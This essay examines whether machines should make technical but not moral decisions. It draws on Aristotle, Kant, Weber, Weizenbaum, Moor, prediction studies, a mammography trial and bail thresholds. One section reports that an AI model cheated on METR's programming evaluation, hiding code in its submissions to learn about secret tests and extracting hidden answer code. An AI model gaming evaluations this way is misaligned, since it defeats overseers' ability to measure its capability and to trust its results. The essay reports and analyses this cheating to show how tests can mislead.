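# Technical and moral decisions: which can be delegated to machines and which should stay with humans

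## What makes a decision technical, and what makes it moral?

A doctor treating an infection chooses the dose of antibiotic most likely to cure the patient. Later, the same doctor has two patients who cannot breathe unaided and one free ventilator, and chooses which of them gets it. Most people would call the first choice technical and the second moral. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a common view is that machines may make technical decisions while moral decisions should stay with people. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher James Moor examined this view in the 1970s. It is useful only if people can tell the two kinds of decision apart.

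A decision is a choice among several possible courses of action. Aristotle noted in *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody deliberates about the past or about things that could not be otherwise. Estimating a patient's chance of survival is therefore not a decision, although a decision may depend on the estimate.

A *technical decision* is a choice of means to a given goal, where an agreed test can check whether the means worked. With the antibiotic, the goal is a cure, and doctors can count how many patients recover on each dose. A *moral decision* is a choice about which goals to pursue, or about how to weigh people's interests and claims against each other. With the ventilator, the doctor has to rank two patients who both have a claim on it. "Moral" here describes the kind of question being decided, so a doctor who gave the ventilator to the richer patient for a bribe would still have made a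 moral decision, though a bad one.

### Delegation, advice and authority

Delegating a decision means giving someone else, or a machine, the power to make it. A doctor who lets a pump set and adjust a dose has delegated the decision, while one who reads a program's suggested dose and then writes the prescription has only taken advice. People can also delegate part of a decision and keep the rest. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) gives the example that many passengers would let a car choose the route, but far fewer would let it choose the destination. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, describes a walking robot whose operator does not decide where each foot lands but has decided to let the robot do so. For Greene, human control consists of that prior decision, since people build the machines and every machine decision is in some sense one that somebody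 delegated.

In practice, the line between taking advice and delegating a decision is blurred. A person who consults a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as GPT or Claude that is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, remains free to ignore the answer. But LLMs have preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, which come from training and from companies' design choices. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who take the output for neutral information may import those preferences into decisions that are formally their own. A person can therefore make the final choice without having weighed the options themselves. The same paper accepts that AI advice can also widen access to expertise and bring up options a person would have missed.

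*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, has a working rule that depends less on how much work the AI does than on the kind of question it is working on. Under this rule, an AI that writes code, manages a calendar or polishes a report raises no concern as long as the user keeps control of the direction and the work is not value-laden. Even an AI that completes a student's whole homework assignment does not generally count as distorting the student's actions, unless the topic is value-laden.

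Being able to decide well is also different from having the authority to decide. A neighbour who invests far better than the owner of some savings still has no right to move the money. Authority comes from ownership, consent or office. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) deals with ability. Many people leave their investments to an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, which makes sense because the adviser's competence outweighs the difference in what the two of them want. The paper applies this reasoning to AI. When a more capable agent's greater reach changes which problems it faces, the decision to delegate depends on expected value, and an agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned agent with limited reach.

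That calculation is useful to someone who already has the authority to make a decision and is considering whether to delegate it, like a client deciding who should manage their savings. Neither patient owns the ventilator in that way, and neither has agreed that whoever best predicts survival may choose between them.

### Craft, skill and instrumental reason

Philosophers distinguished technical from moral decisions long before computers, though not all in the same way. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by observing that each art has its own end, such as health for medicine, a vessel for shipbuilding and victory for strategy. In Book VI, Aristotle separates making from acting. Craft (*techne*) is a reasoned capacity to make things, with architecture as his example. Making always has an end beyond itself, such as the house, while good action is its own end. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*)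 is the capacity to deliberate well about the good life in general, rather than about what serves health or strength in particular. Aristotle adds that someone who errs on purpose is better at a craft than someone who can't help erring, but worse in practical wisdom.

For Aristotle, someone who is only choosing means may still need practical wisdom, so craft and wisdom do not divide neatly into means and ends. He calls the ability to hit any target cleverness, which is admirable if the target is noble and mere smartness if it is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good character, because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. On his account, virtue sets the target and practical wisdom finds the right means to it.

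In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Immanuel Kant uses "technical" for rules of skill, which state what a person must do to reach some end, regardless of whether the end is good. A physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally valuable as instructions if both work. Moral imperatives, by contrast, command an action without making it conditional on any further purpose. Kant thought that parents have their children learn skills for all sorts of possible ends but commonly neglect to train the children's judgement about which ends are worth having.

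Kant placed counsels of prudence, which concern a person's own happiness, between skill and morality. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say definitely what that would take. Riches may bring envy and anxiety, and a long life may be miserable. So prudence has no firm rules, only advice, such as to be frugal and polite, that experience shows to work on average.

The sociologist Max Weber drew the distinction again in the early twentieth century, when he classified types of human action. His *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* describes people as instrumentally rational when they use their expectations about things and other people as means to ends they have chosen. They are value-rational when they follow a conviction about duty, honour or some cause for its own sake, whatever the prospects of success. *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* (Weintraub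 and Soares, 2005) explains that instrumental rationality allows any means that works, while value rationality tends to require some means and forbid others. Instrumental rationality differs from technical decision-making because Weber included in it the weighing of different ends by their relative importance, which is already settled when a decision is technical.

### Three tests

The definitions lead to three questions about any decision. Is it a choice of means or of ends? Is there an agreed test of success? Must the decider weigh people's conflicting interests? Four cases show how far the answers agree.

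| Decision | Means or ends? | Agreed test of success? | Conflicting interests to weigh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Means; the rules fix the goal | Yes, winning | Opposed interests, but nothing to weigh |
| A bridge's safety margin | Both | Yes for strength, no for how much safety is enough | Yes, between those who cross and those who pay |
| The last ventilator | Means if the hospital has set a goal, otherwise ends | Yes for survival, no for fairness | Yes |
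| A choice of career | Mostly ends | No | Few or none |

Chess is the easy case, but even here a careless version of the conflict test goes wrong. The players' interests could hardly be more opposed, since one wins only if the other loses, and nobody thinks that this makes moving a bishop a moral decision. The reason is that neither player owes the other any consideration for wanting to win. Both accepted the rules when they sat down. The test has to ask whether the decider must weigh people's claims, which is a narrower matter than whether people want different things. (A grandmother who plays a weak move so that her grandson can win has changed the goal, and she has made a small moral decision in doing so.)

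The agreed test that makes a decision technical is often a test of how well a way of deciding works over many cases. A chess player can win despite a bad move, so it takes many games or deep analysis to judge the move. Similarly, one patient's recovery proves little about the dose of an antibiotic, because nobody sees what another dose would have done for that patient. Doctors have to compare doses across many patients.

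A bridge's safety margin is the strength engineers add beyond what the heaviest expected load requires. Once someone has set an acceptable chance of collapse, finding a design that meets it is technical work, which engineers can check by calculation and by testing steel samples under load. How small that chance should be is a moral question, because a stronger bridge costs more and some of the people paying might prefer a clinic. Experience does not settle this question, since a century of use can show that the margin was large enough but not whether it was too large. When a building code sets the margin, the engineer's task becomes technical, but only because the committee that wrote the code has already made the moral choice.

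The same thing can happen with the ventilator, where it is more troubling. Suppose the hospital has adopted the rule of saving as many lives as possible. Choosing the patient with the better odds then serves a given goal, and staff can compare their predictions with who survives. By two of the three tests, the decision looks technical. But the patients' claims conflict as much as before, and the rule has settled the conflict against the patient with the worse odds. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, doubts that there is an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to those who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. Counting survivors cannot settle this question, because choosing survival as the measure already favors those who would benefit most.

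A further difficulty with the means-or-ends test is that means can be wrong in themselves. Kant imagines a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he cannot. The promise may work perfectly as a way of getting the money, but it is still wrong. Greene gives Conn a similar example of an employer who tells somebody to solve a problem, without adding that they should avoid killing anyone, breaking the law or spending all the company's money. A person who delegates a goal relies on the other party to respect limits that nobody states. Choosing between means is therefore purely technical only when all of them are already acceptable.

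The conflict test gives a different result from the other tests on the choice of career. Take a person with no dependants who could become a musician or an accountant. Nobody else has much of a claim in the matter, yet the choice is plainly about ends, and there is no agreed test of success. Kozlovski, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, argues that there may not even be a right answer. Suppose that only financial security and artistic pleasure count, that each job is better on one of them, and that neither seems better overall. If the jobs were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. But adding 500 dollars a year to the accountant's salary need not make accounting better than music, so the jobs were not equal. Chang describes such options as "on a par", and Kozlovski concludes that the chooser has to commit to one kind of life, because there is no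 best option to discover.

A sceptic can reply that one job is better but the chooser cannot tell which, and that another 500 dollars would not be enough to reveal it. The argument needs the premise that neither job is better, which the example makes plausible but does not prove. The dispute matters less than it might seem for sorting decisions into technical and moral ones, because on either view there is no agreed test for which job is better.

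The career decision counts as moral in the broad sense defined here because it is a choice of goals. In everyday speech we would call it personal, and Kant would call it prudence. *Who's in Charge?* also uses a broad category. Its value-laden topics include ethical and political judgements, major life decisions, and setting priorities among competing values. A drawback of the broad sense is that it covers two decisions that raise different worries about delegation, since a bad choice between two patients may wrong one of them, while a bad choice of career by a person with no dependants wrongs nobody.

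### Stakes are a separate matter

None of the three tests depends on how much is at stake. Choosing the antibiotic dose is a technical decision even if the patient's life depends on it, because it is a choice of means that doctors can check. A parent dividing the last of a cake between two children is making a moral decision, even though almost nothing is at stake, because the parent has to weigh their claims.

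A decision can be technical even when the stakes are high, though people often use stakes as the dividing line. Kozlovski rejects the proposal that AI might choose our toothpaste and lunch while we choose where to live and whom to marry, because AI systems already trade stocks, decide who is eligible for a loan and drive cars. The loan is a poor example, since a lender who sets the terms of eligibility is also deciding how to treat the applicants. The stock trade is enough to make his point. The sum may be huge, but the goal is a return and anyone can see the result. He also rejects a line between personal and impersonal decisions. If there were a correct answer about which job suits a person best, it would be absurd for that person to ignore it just because the decision was personal.

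The stakes of a decision affect how much proof of competence people should want before they delegate it, and how closely they should check afterwards. A hospital should ask for far stronger evidence about dosing software than a driver does about a map application, although both programs make technical decisions.

### Mixed decisions

The antibiotic dose looks like a purely technical decision only because the example fixed the goal as the best chance of a cure. Some antibiotics can damage hearing at high doses. If a higher dose makes a cure slightly more likely but also increases the risk of deafness, somebody has to decide how much risk to the patient's hearing is worth taking for a better chance of recovery. Heavy use of antibiotics also encourages resistant bacteria, so the interests of later patients matter too. Estimating the probabilities of these outcomes is a technical matter, but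 the trial data won't show how to weigh them against each other.

A decision like this, which has both a technical and a moral part, is a *mixed decision*. The bridge and ventilator decisions are also mixed, and mixed decisions may well be the norm. Weber thought it very unusual for a concrete action to belong to only one of his types. Somebody would have to separate the two parts of a mixed decision to give the technical part to a machine and the moral part to a person, and it is not obvious that this is always possible.

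## Why trust machines with technical decisions but not moral ones?

Mixed decisions are awkward for the view that machines should make only technical decisions, but they do not explain why anyone holds it. The argument behind the view runs roughly like this:

1. People can sort decisions into technical ones and moral ones.
2. For technical decisions, results can show whether a machine is competent.
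3. For moral decisions, results cannot show this, or else competence requires something that machines lack.
4. People should delegate a decision to a machine only if somebody can show that the machine is competent to make it.
5. So technical decisions are the only ones that people should delegate to machines.

The later sections test these premises. People who give the argument seldom state the fourth line, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

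The line about moral competence contains two claims. If results cannot show moral competence, a machine might be an excellent moral judge without anyone being able to tell. If moral competence requires something machines lack, such as emotion or a human upbringing, no machine is a good moral judge, whatever decisions it makes. The claim about results also applies to people. A magistrate who has passed sentence for thirty years has no record of correct sentences comparable to a surgeon's record of surviving patients. Anyone who rejects machine judges because they lack such a record has to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out human magistrates.

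### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who lets the client do most of the talking. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and mostly turned the user's own words back into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's account of being startled that people became emotionally involved with the program so quickly.

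In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can ultimately turn into a program, from choosing, which depends on judgement. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, judgement can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first assigning each a number. Someone choosing between accountancy and music has to compare them this way, since financial security and artistic pleasure share no unit.

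Weizenbaum then argued that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists. He thought it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. He accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct, but he objected that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

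In April 1976, Weizenbaum answered a hostile review by the computer scientist John McCarthy. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that this intelligence will always be alien to some range of human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person who grows up among other people.

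McCarthy saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, while harming the patient. He feared that patients treated by a program would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and he could not see how that would be a cure in any full sense of the word. Treating a mental disorder looks like a technical decision, with recovery as the goal and the number of recovered patients as the test. McCarthy would have counted patients whose symptoms went away, but Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong test because a patient could lose the symptoms and still be worse off.

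In a 1972 article that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum also complained that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. That would be a problem even if the machine were usually right.

The distinction between deciding and choosing is close to the one between technical and moral decisions, but the psychiatrist's work involves both kinds of decision. Whether to treat a patient against their will is a moral decision, while the patient's likelihood of relapse is a prediction that can be checked against later events.

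### Moor's reply

Moor thought Weizenbaum had simply declared the answer to a question that required evidence. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) first addresses the objection that computers do not really make decisions. In a narrow sense, even a coin toss makes a decision, since it selects a course of action. In a broad sense, making a decision includes looking for options and weighing them. Moor's example of a computer doing this is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of board features. It adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself, and went from playing poorly to beating a champion. Moor did not think it mattered that the program was not conscious of what it was doing, because drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

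Moor considered how well a computer can do an intellectual task an empirical question, and in 1979 he thought it was still open for most tasks. He found too little evidence to support the forecasts of either enthusiasts or critics. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind within the foreseeable future, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely.

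He then argued that what counts as evidence of competence depends on the standards for the decision. Under *clear standards*, everyone can judge each decision, or each series of decisions, as right or wrong. For example, if someone who bets on horses routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how, and his reasons matter little if he keeps losing. Under *fuzzy standards*, some decisions are hard to judge as right or wrong, and justifications matter more the fuzzier the standards are. Nobody can count how many correct grades a professor has given, for instance, but a colleague can read an essay and ask why it got a B.

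A medical program called MYCIN showed that a computer could meet this kind of demand. It asked a doctor about a patient with a bacterial infection, applied more than 200 rules and recommended drugs. It could also explain why it asked for a piece of information and how it had reached its conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Experts disagreed about the right treatment in some cases, so MYCIN could not have a complete record of right and wrong answers. Treating an infection is an almost purely technical decision, so technical decisions can also lack clear standards.

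Judges and psychiatrists also work under fuzzy standards, and Moor replies to Weizenbaum that people should look at the computer's reasons. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice, though it may never do so. Weizenbaum never said whether the "bases" he found unacceptable were the machine's inner workings or the reasons it could offer, and Moor finds no proof that either must be unacceptable. Moor also answers the charge that computers are outsiders to human life. An outsider may lack information, he argues, but can still be competent once informed. A visiting physician may treat members of an isolated tribe better than any of them could. Similarly, a computer may be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one.

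The infection example is not enough to support Moor's argument. Choosing the right antibiotic does not depend on knowing what a fever feels like, but deciding whether five years in prison is too harsh may well depend on some understanding of what serving that sentence is like. Moor gives no reason to think that information alone would provide that understanding.

Moor's test of justifications also has a gap, because a program can give a good justification that doesn't show how it reached its decision. MYCIN's explanations did show this, because the same rules produced both its recommendations and its explanations. But a good barrister can write an excellent brief for either side, so the brief shows only skill at writing briefs. Moor considers evidence about a program's inner workings useful in practice, but not essential if the program performs well enough. The test also requires examiners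 who can already tell good moral reasons from bad ones.

Moor opposes trusting computers automatically, though. He imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. He writes that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

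### Three dubious maxims and one exception

People might have reason to forbid a computer from making a decision even if it is competent to do so. Moor examines three general rules about decisions that computers should never make, which he calls dubious maxims, and gives a counterexample to each.

The first proposed limit is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently decide which shoe you put on first in the morning, but your life would be worse for it. Moor thinks, however, that doctors' wish to keep making medical decisions would have to give way if a computer decided far better than they did and so saved many lives.

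According to another maxim, computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor replies that some factory work and long journeys in space are so boring or dangerous that it would be better to give them to a machine and accept somewhat worse decisions. So if people should delegate only to competent machines, how much competence is enough depends partly on the boredom or danger people are spared.

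Moor thought the most reasonable maxim was the last, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. But he asks the reader to imagine that computer-driven cars kill and injure far fewer people than human-driven cars, and that the accident rate soars whenever a human takes over. There would then be a strong case for removing the override. The example supports taking the override away from individual drivers, but it does not show that a society should give up the power to withdraw the cars, which it would want to keep in case the accident figures changed.

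Moor treats computer decision-making as an instrument, so for each situation people should find out whether using a computer would better serve their goals and values. This leads him to one exception, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering and the search for truth. By definition, he says, there are no further values by which to judge these. He adds that since we want computers to work for our ends, we should not let them change those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of ours.

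Moor thought that his exception for basic values would not restrict computers much, because people rarely decide to change those values. That is doubtful once the exception also covers priorities among values, since setting a bridge's safety margin or deciding which patient gets the only ventilator requires ranking one value against another. If the exception covers every such ranking, it includes much of medicine, law and public spending. If it covers only the most general priorities, a computer told to value both lives and fairness could still decide, patient by patient, how much each value counts. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected to Moor's attempt to separate these two levels of decision.

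Moor insists that people remain responsible for the decisions they delegate. They cannot sue a computer, so they have to keep asking how its competence has been demonstrated and why, given their values, using it in this situation is better. He expects economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

### The record on technical decisions

Evidence that a mechanical procedure can beat an expert is older than Weizenbaum's book. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person from the same information, such as test results, a life history and an interviewer's ratings. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a prediction. The mechanical method uses a formula or statistical table instead. Researchers can later check which method was right more often.

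In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl drew on 136 comparisons of expert and mechanical prediction over a wide range of outcomes. The mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. Experts seem to be good at gathering information but less good at combining it.

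These formulas were far simpler than what people now call AI, and they did some of the psychiatric work that Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for humans. But they only made predictions. A formula that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending doesn't determine how much risk is too much for release. Weizenbaum could have accepted all 136 results, since he had already conceded that a computer might be right.

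The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a current system in ordinary breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard way, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software first scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

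According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, the trial had earlier found that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A method that finds more cancers may still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening.

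The final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report these figures:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
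| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which is the source of the 12% in AusDoc's headline. The trial was designed to test whether AI would increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which rules out an increase that large, but chance could account for the whole reduction. The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance.

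The number of cancers found is also not quite what patients care about. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have done any harm. Some overdiagnosis is possible, because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some might have become dangerous later, in which case finding them early was valuable, but others might not.

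In the Swedish hospitals, the software decided whether a second radiologist would look at the images, but radiologists still decided which women to call back. ScreenTrustCAD, a study included in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), came closer to testing AI as a replacement for radiologists. It compared different combinations of readers on the same examinations. AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did. AI alone found 0.98 times as many, which was within the margin the researchers had set. Health services remain more cautious than they might need to be, given these results. In *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, NHS England announces a British trial with nearly 700,000 women and promises that a specialist will still see every scan.

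A capable machine does not guarantee better decisions by the people who use it. Sánchez found clear benefits in narrow detection tasks such as reading mammograms, but not in open-ended diagnosis, for which his review includes a single randomised trial. In that trial, GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on written cases on its own, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%.

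### When a clear test misleads

Test results show competence only if the test measures what people wanted from the decision. A test can fail to do this even in computer programming, where the standards look very clear because a program either passes its tests or does not.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures how long a programming task can be before a model starts to fail at it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 tasks that take a human anything from a few minutes to a day. It then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

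In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the secret tests its program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

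METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the figure above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but also removed the only data on several of the most informative long tasks, which widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, so it relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI to judge how capable the model was.

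METR could not have settled which figure to use by running the same tests again, because somebody had to decide what the score was for. A company that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure, because its own problems have no hidden answer to steal. Someone worried about what the model could do to a computer network might see the same theft as a sign of considerable skill.

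Mammography is less open to this problem, because a cancer that appears eighteen months later does so regardless of how the software arrived at its score. Someone reading mammograms could avoid missing cancers by calling every woman back, so the Swedish researchers also reported specificity. Results can therefore show technical competence, provided someone has also checked how the machine got them. The checker should also be free to publish what they find. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

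### What would moral competence be?

Whether anything similar could show moral competence depends on what moral competence is. That is partly a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which do not depend on what anybody thinks of them. On this view, a competent moral judge reliably gets those facts right, and there could be moral experts just as there are expert radiologists. A machine could be one of them, but it would be hard to find out whether it was. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because doctors later diagnosed them independently of the first reading. There is no such independent test for moral decisions. People would have to compare the machine's decisions with their own moral judgements, so they would mark it wrong wherever it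 was right and they were mistaken.

A realist can still get some evidence about a machine's moral judgment from cases where people are confident of the answer. A machine that approves of torture for fun has failed. If a machine trained only on texts from before 1700 concluded that slavery was wrong, against most of its training texts, we would be impressed, and we might give its answers more weight on questions that still divide us. But this would be weak evidence, because a machine that does well on settled questions may do badly on the disputed ones, where people would want its help.

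If there are no such independent facts, moral truth may depend on human attitudes, so that the right decision is whatever the people concerned would endorse if they were well informed and had thought it through. This would make a machine's competence easier to test. The machine could predict what a community would endorse after a month of discussion, and researchers could then hold the discussion and check the prediction. This would be another comparison of clinical and mechanical prediction, and experts have not done well in those. The test would be imperfect, since a month of discussion may not be enough. Passing it would show that the machine could identify what people valued, but would not give it the authority to act for them.

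Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe anything. A machine without attitudes would then make no moral judgements, however well it imitated them. This view is the most favourable to the claim that moral competence requires something machines lack, although whether LLMs have states that work like attitudes is an empirical question. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. If they are right, nobody has moral competence, so a machine's lack of it is no reason to prefer a human judge.

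The case for Moor's exception depends partly on which of these views is true. He says there are no further values by which to judge our basic ones. A realist would answer that a society can be wrong about its basic values, as slave-owning societies were, and that a machine might in principle notice the mistake before the society did. Moor's other reason, that we want computers to serve our ends, does not depend on metaethics. It supports caution about machines but does not prove that our ends are right.

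Weizenbaum distrusted the idea of moral expertise. He had written in his book that people with a clear sense of their own identity do not need to ask how they should act. McCarthy found this menacing, because he thought it would take a priesthood to apply it to particular cases. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, that people do not need "expert" guidance on moral questions. He may be right about much of ordinary life, where most people know that they should keep a promise or return a wallet. But two doctors with a clear sense of who they are can still disagree about which patient should get the ventilator, and they cannot work out which of them is right by knowing themselves better.

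## Can the technical part of a decision be separated from the moral part?

If most decisions are mixed, a rule that machines may make only technical decisions leaves them little to do, unless people can separate the technical part of a decision from the moral part. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to do this. It assigns one number to the probability of each outcome under each option and another to how good or bad that outcome would be. Only the probabilities can be checked against later events. A machine could therefore supply the probabilities and people the values, and choosing an option would then be a matter of arithmetic.

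### One forecast, three decisions

In the United States, a judge decides whether a person charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a program forecasts the probability *p* that the defendant will commit an offence if released. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would not have offended, and R the harm of releasing someone who offends. For simplicity, suppose the other two outcomes do no harm.

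If the judge detains the defendant, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that this was a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × D. If the judge releases the defendant, the expected cost is *p* × R. Detention has the lower expected cost when *p* × R is greater than (1 − *p*) × D, which rearranges to:

*p* > D / (D + R)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the level of risk above which the judge should detain. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other.

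| How bad the mistakes are | Threshold | A defendant with a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 0.5 | Released |
| Releasing an offender is three times as bad | 0.25 | Detained |
| Detaining a harmless person is ten times as bad | 0.91 | Released |

The defendant and the forecast are the same in every row. A program that estimated risk perfectly would still have no basis for choosing between the rows. The last row resembles the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, although Blackstone was referring to past crimes.

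Published estimates of the ratio vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that wrongly rating an offender as low risk is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating a harmless person as high risk. The formula gives a threshold of 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 10% risk would go home under the first threshold and to jail under the second.

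The formula also contains less obvious moral assumptions. It treats detaining someone who would have offended as harmless, although that person may lose a job and a home before any court has convicted them. It also uses a single R for every offence, so a stolen bicycle counts as much as a stabbing. An analyst can correct both faults by listing more outcomes and giving each its own weight. People then have more value judgments to make, but these stay separate from the forecast.

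### The Denver bullets

A dispute over police ammunition illustrates the method. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a person able to fire back after being hit. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said flattened on impact and was less likely to pass through the body or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries and were in fact outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. One proposal, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

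The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman (1976) thought everyone was arguing about which bullet to buy before deciding what a bullet should do. As a result, politicians were making judgments about ballistics and ballistics experts were making political judgments, both outside their expertise. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Hammond and Adelman divided the work.

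Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered, and three emerged: the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. The policymakers should have decided how much each effect counted, but they could not agree, so the researchers suggested counting all three equally. They then combined the ratings with these weights to give each bullet an overall score.

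The bullet they found stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the chief had wanted. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began using it.

This worked so well partly because a bullet can stop people better without injuring them more, although both sides had argued as if it couldn't. The experts' ratings showed that stopping someone depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depend on how deeply the bullet penetrates. One bullet could therefore be better than the old one on all three counts, so people who disagreed about how to weight them could still agree that it was an improvement.

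The weights mattered for choosing among the best bullets. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one of them. Any set of weights would have picked one of these eight, but different weights could have picked different ones. Much of his article argues that exact weights matter surprisingly little in prediction, because formulas with quite different weights tend to rank cases in much the same order. He adds that this seems to hold as long as the factors are not negatively correlated. The argument does not apply to the eight bullets on the frontier, because any of them that is better on stopping power than another is also worse on harm.

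Hammond and Adelman's suggestion of equal weights was also a value judgement. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who thought stopping power and harm mattered equally would have given each a half. The suggestion carried authority only because the council accepted the result.

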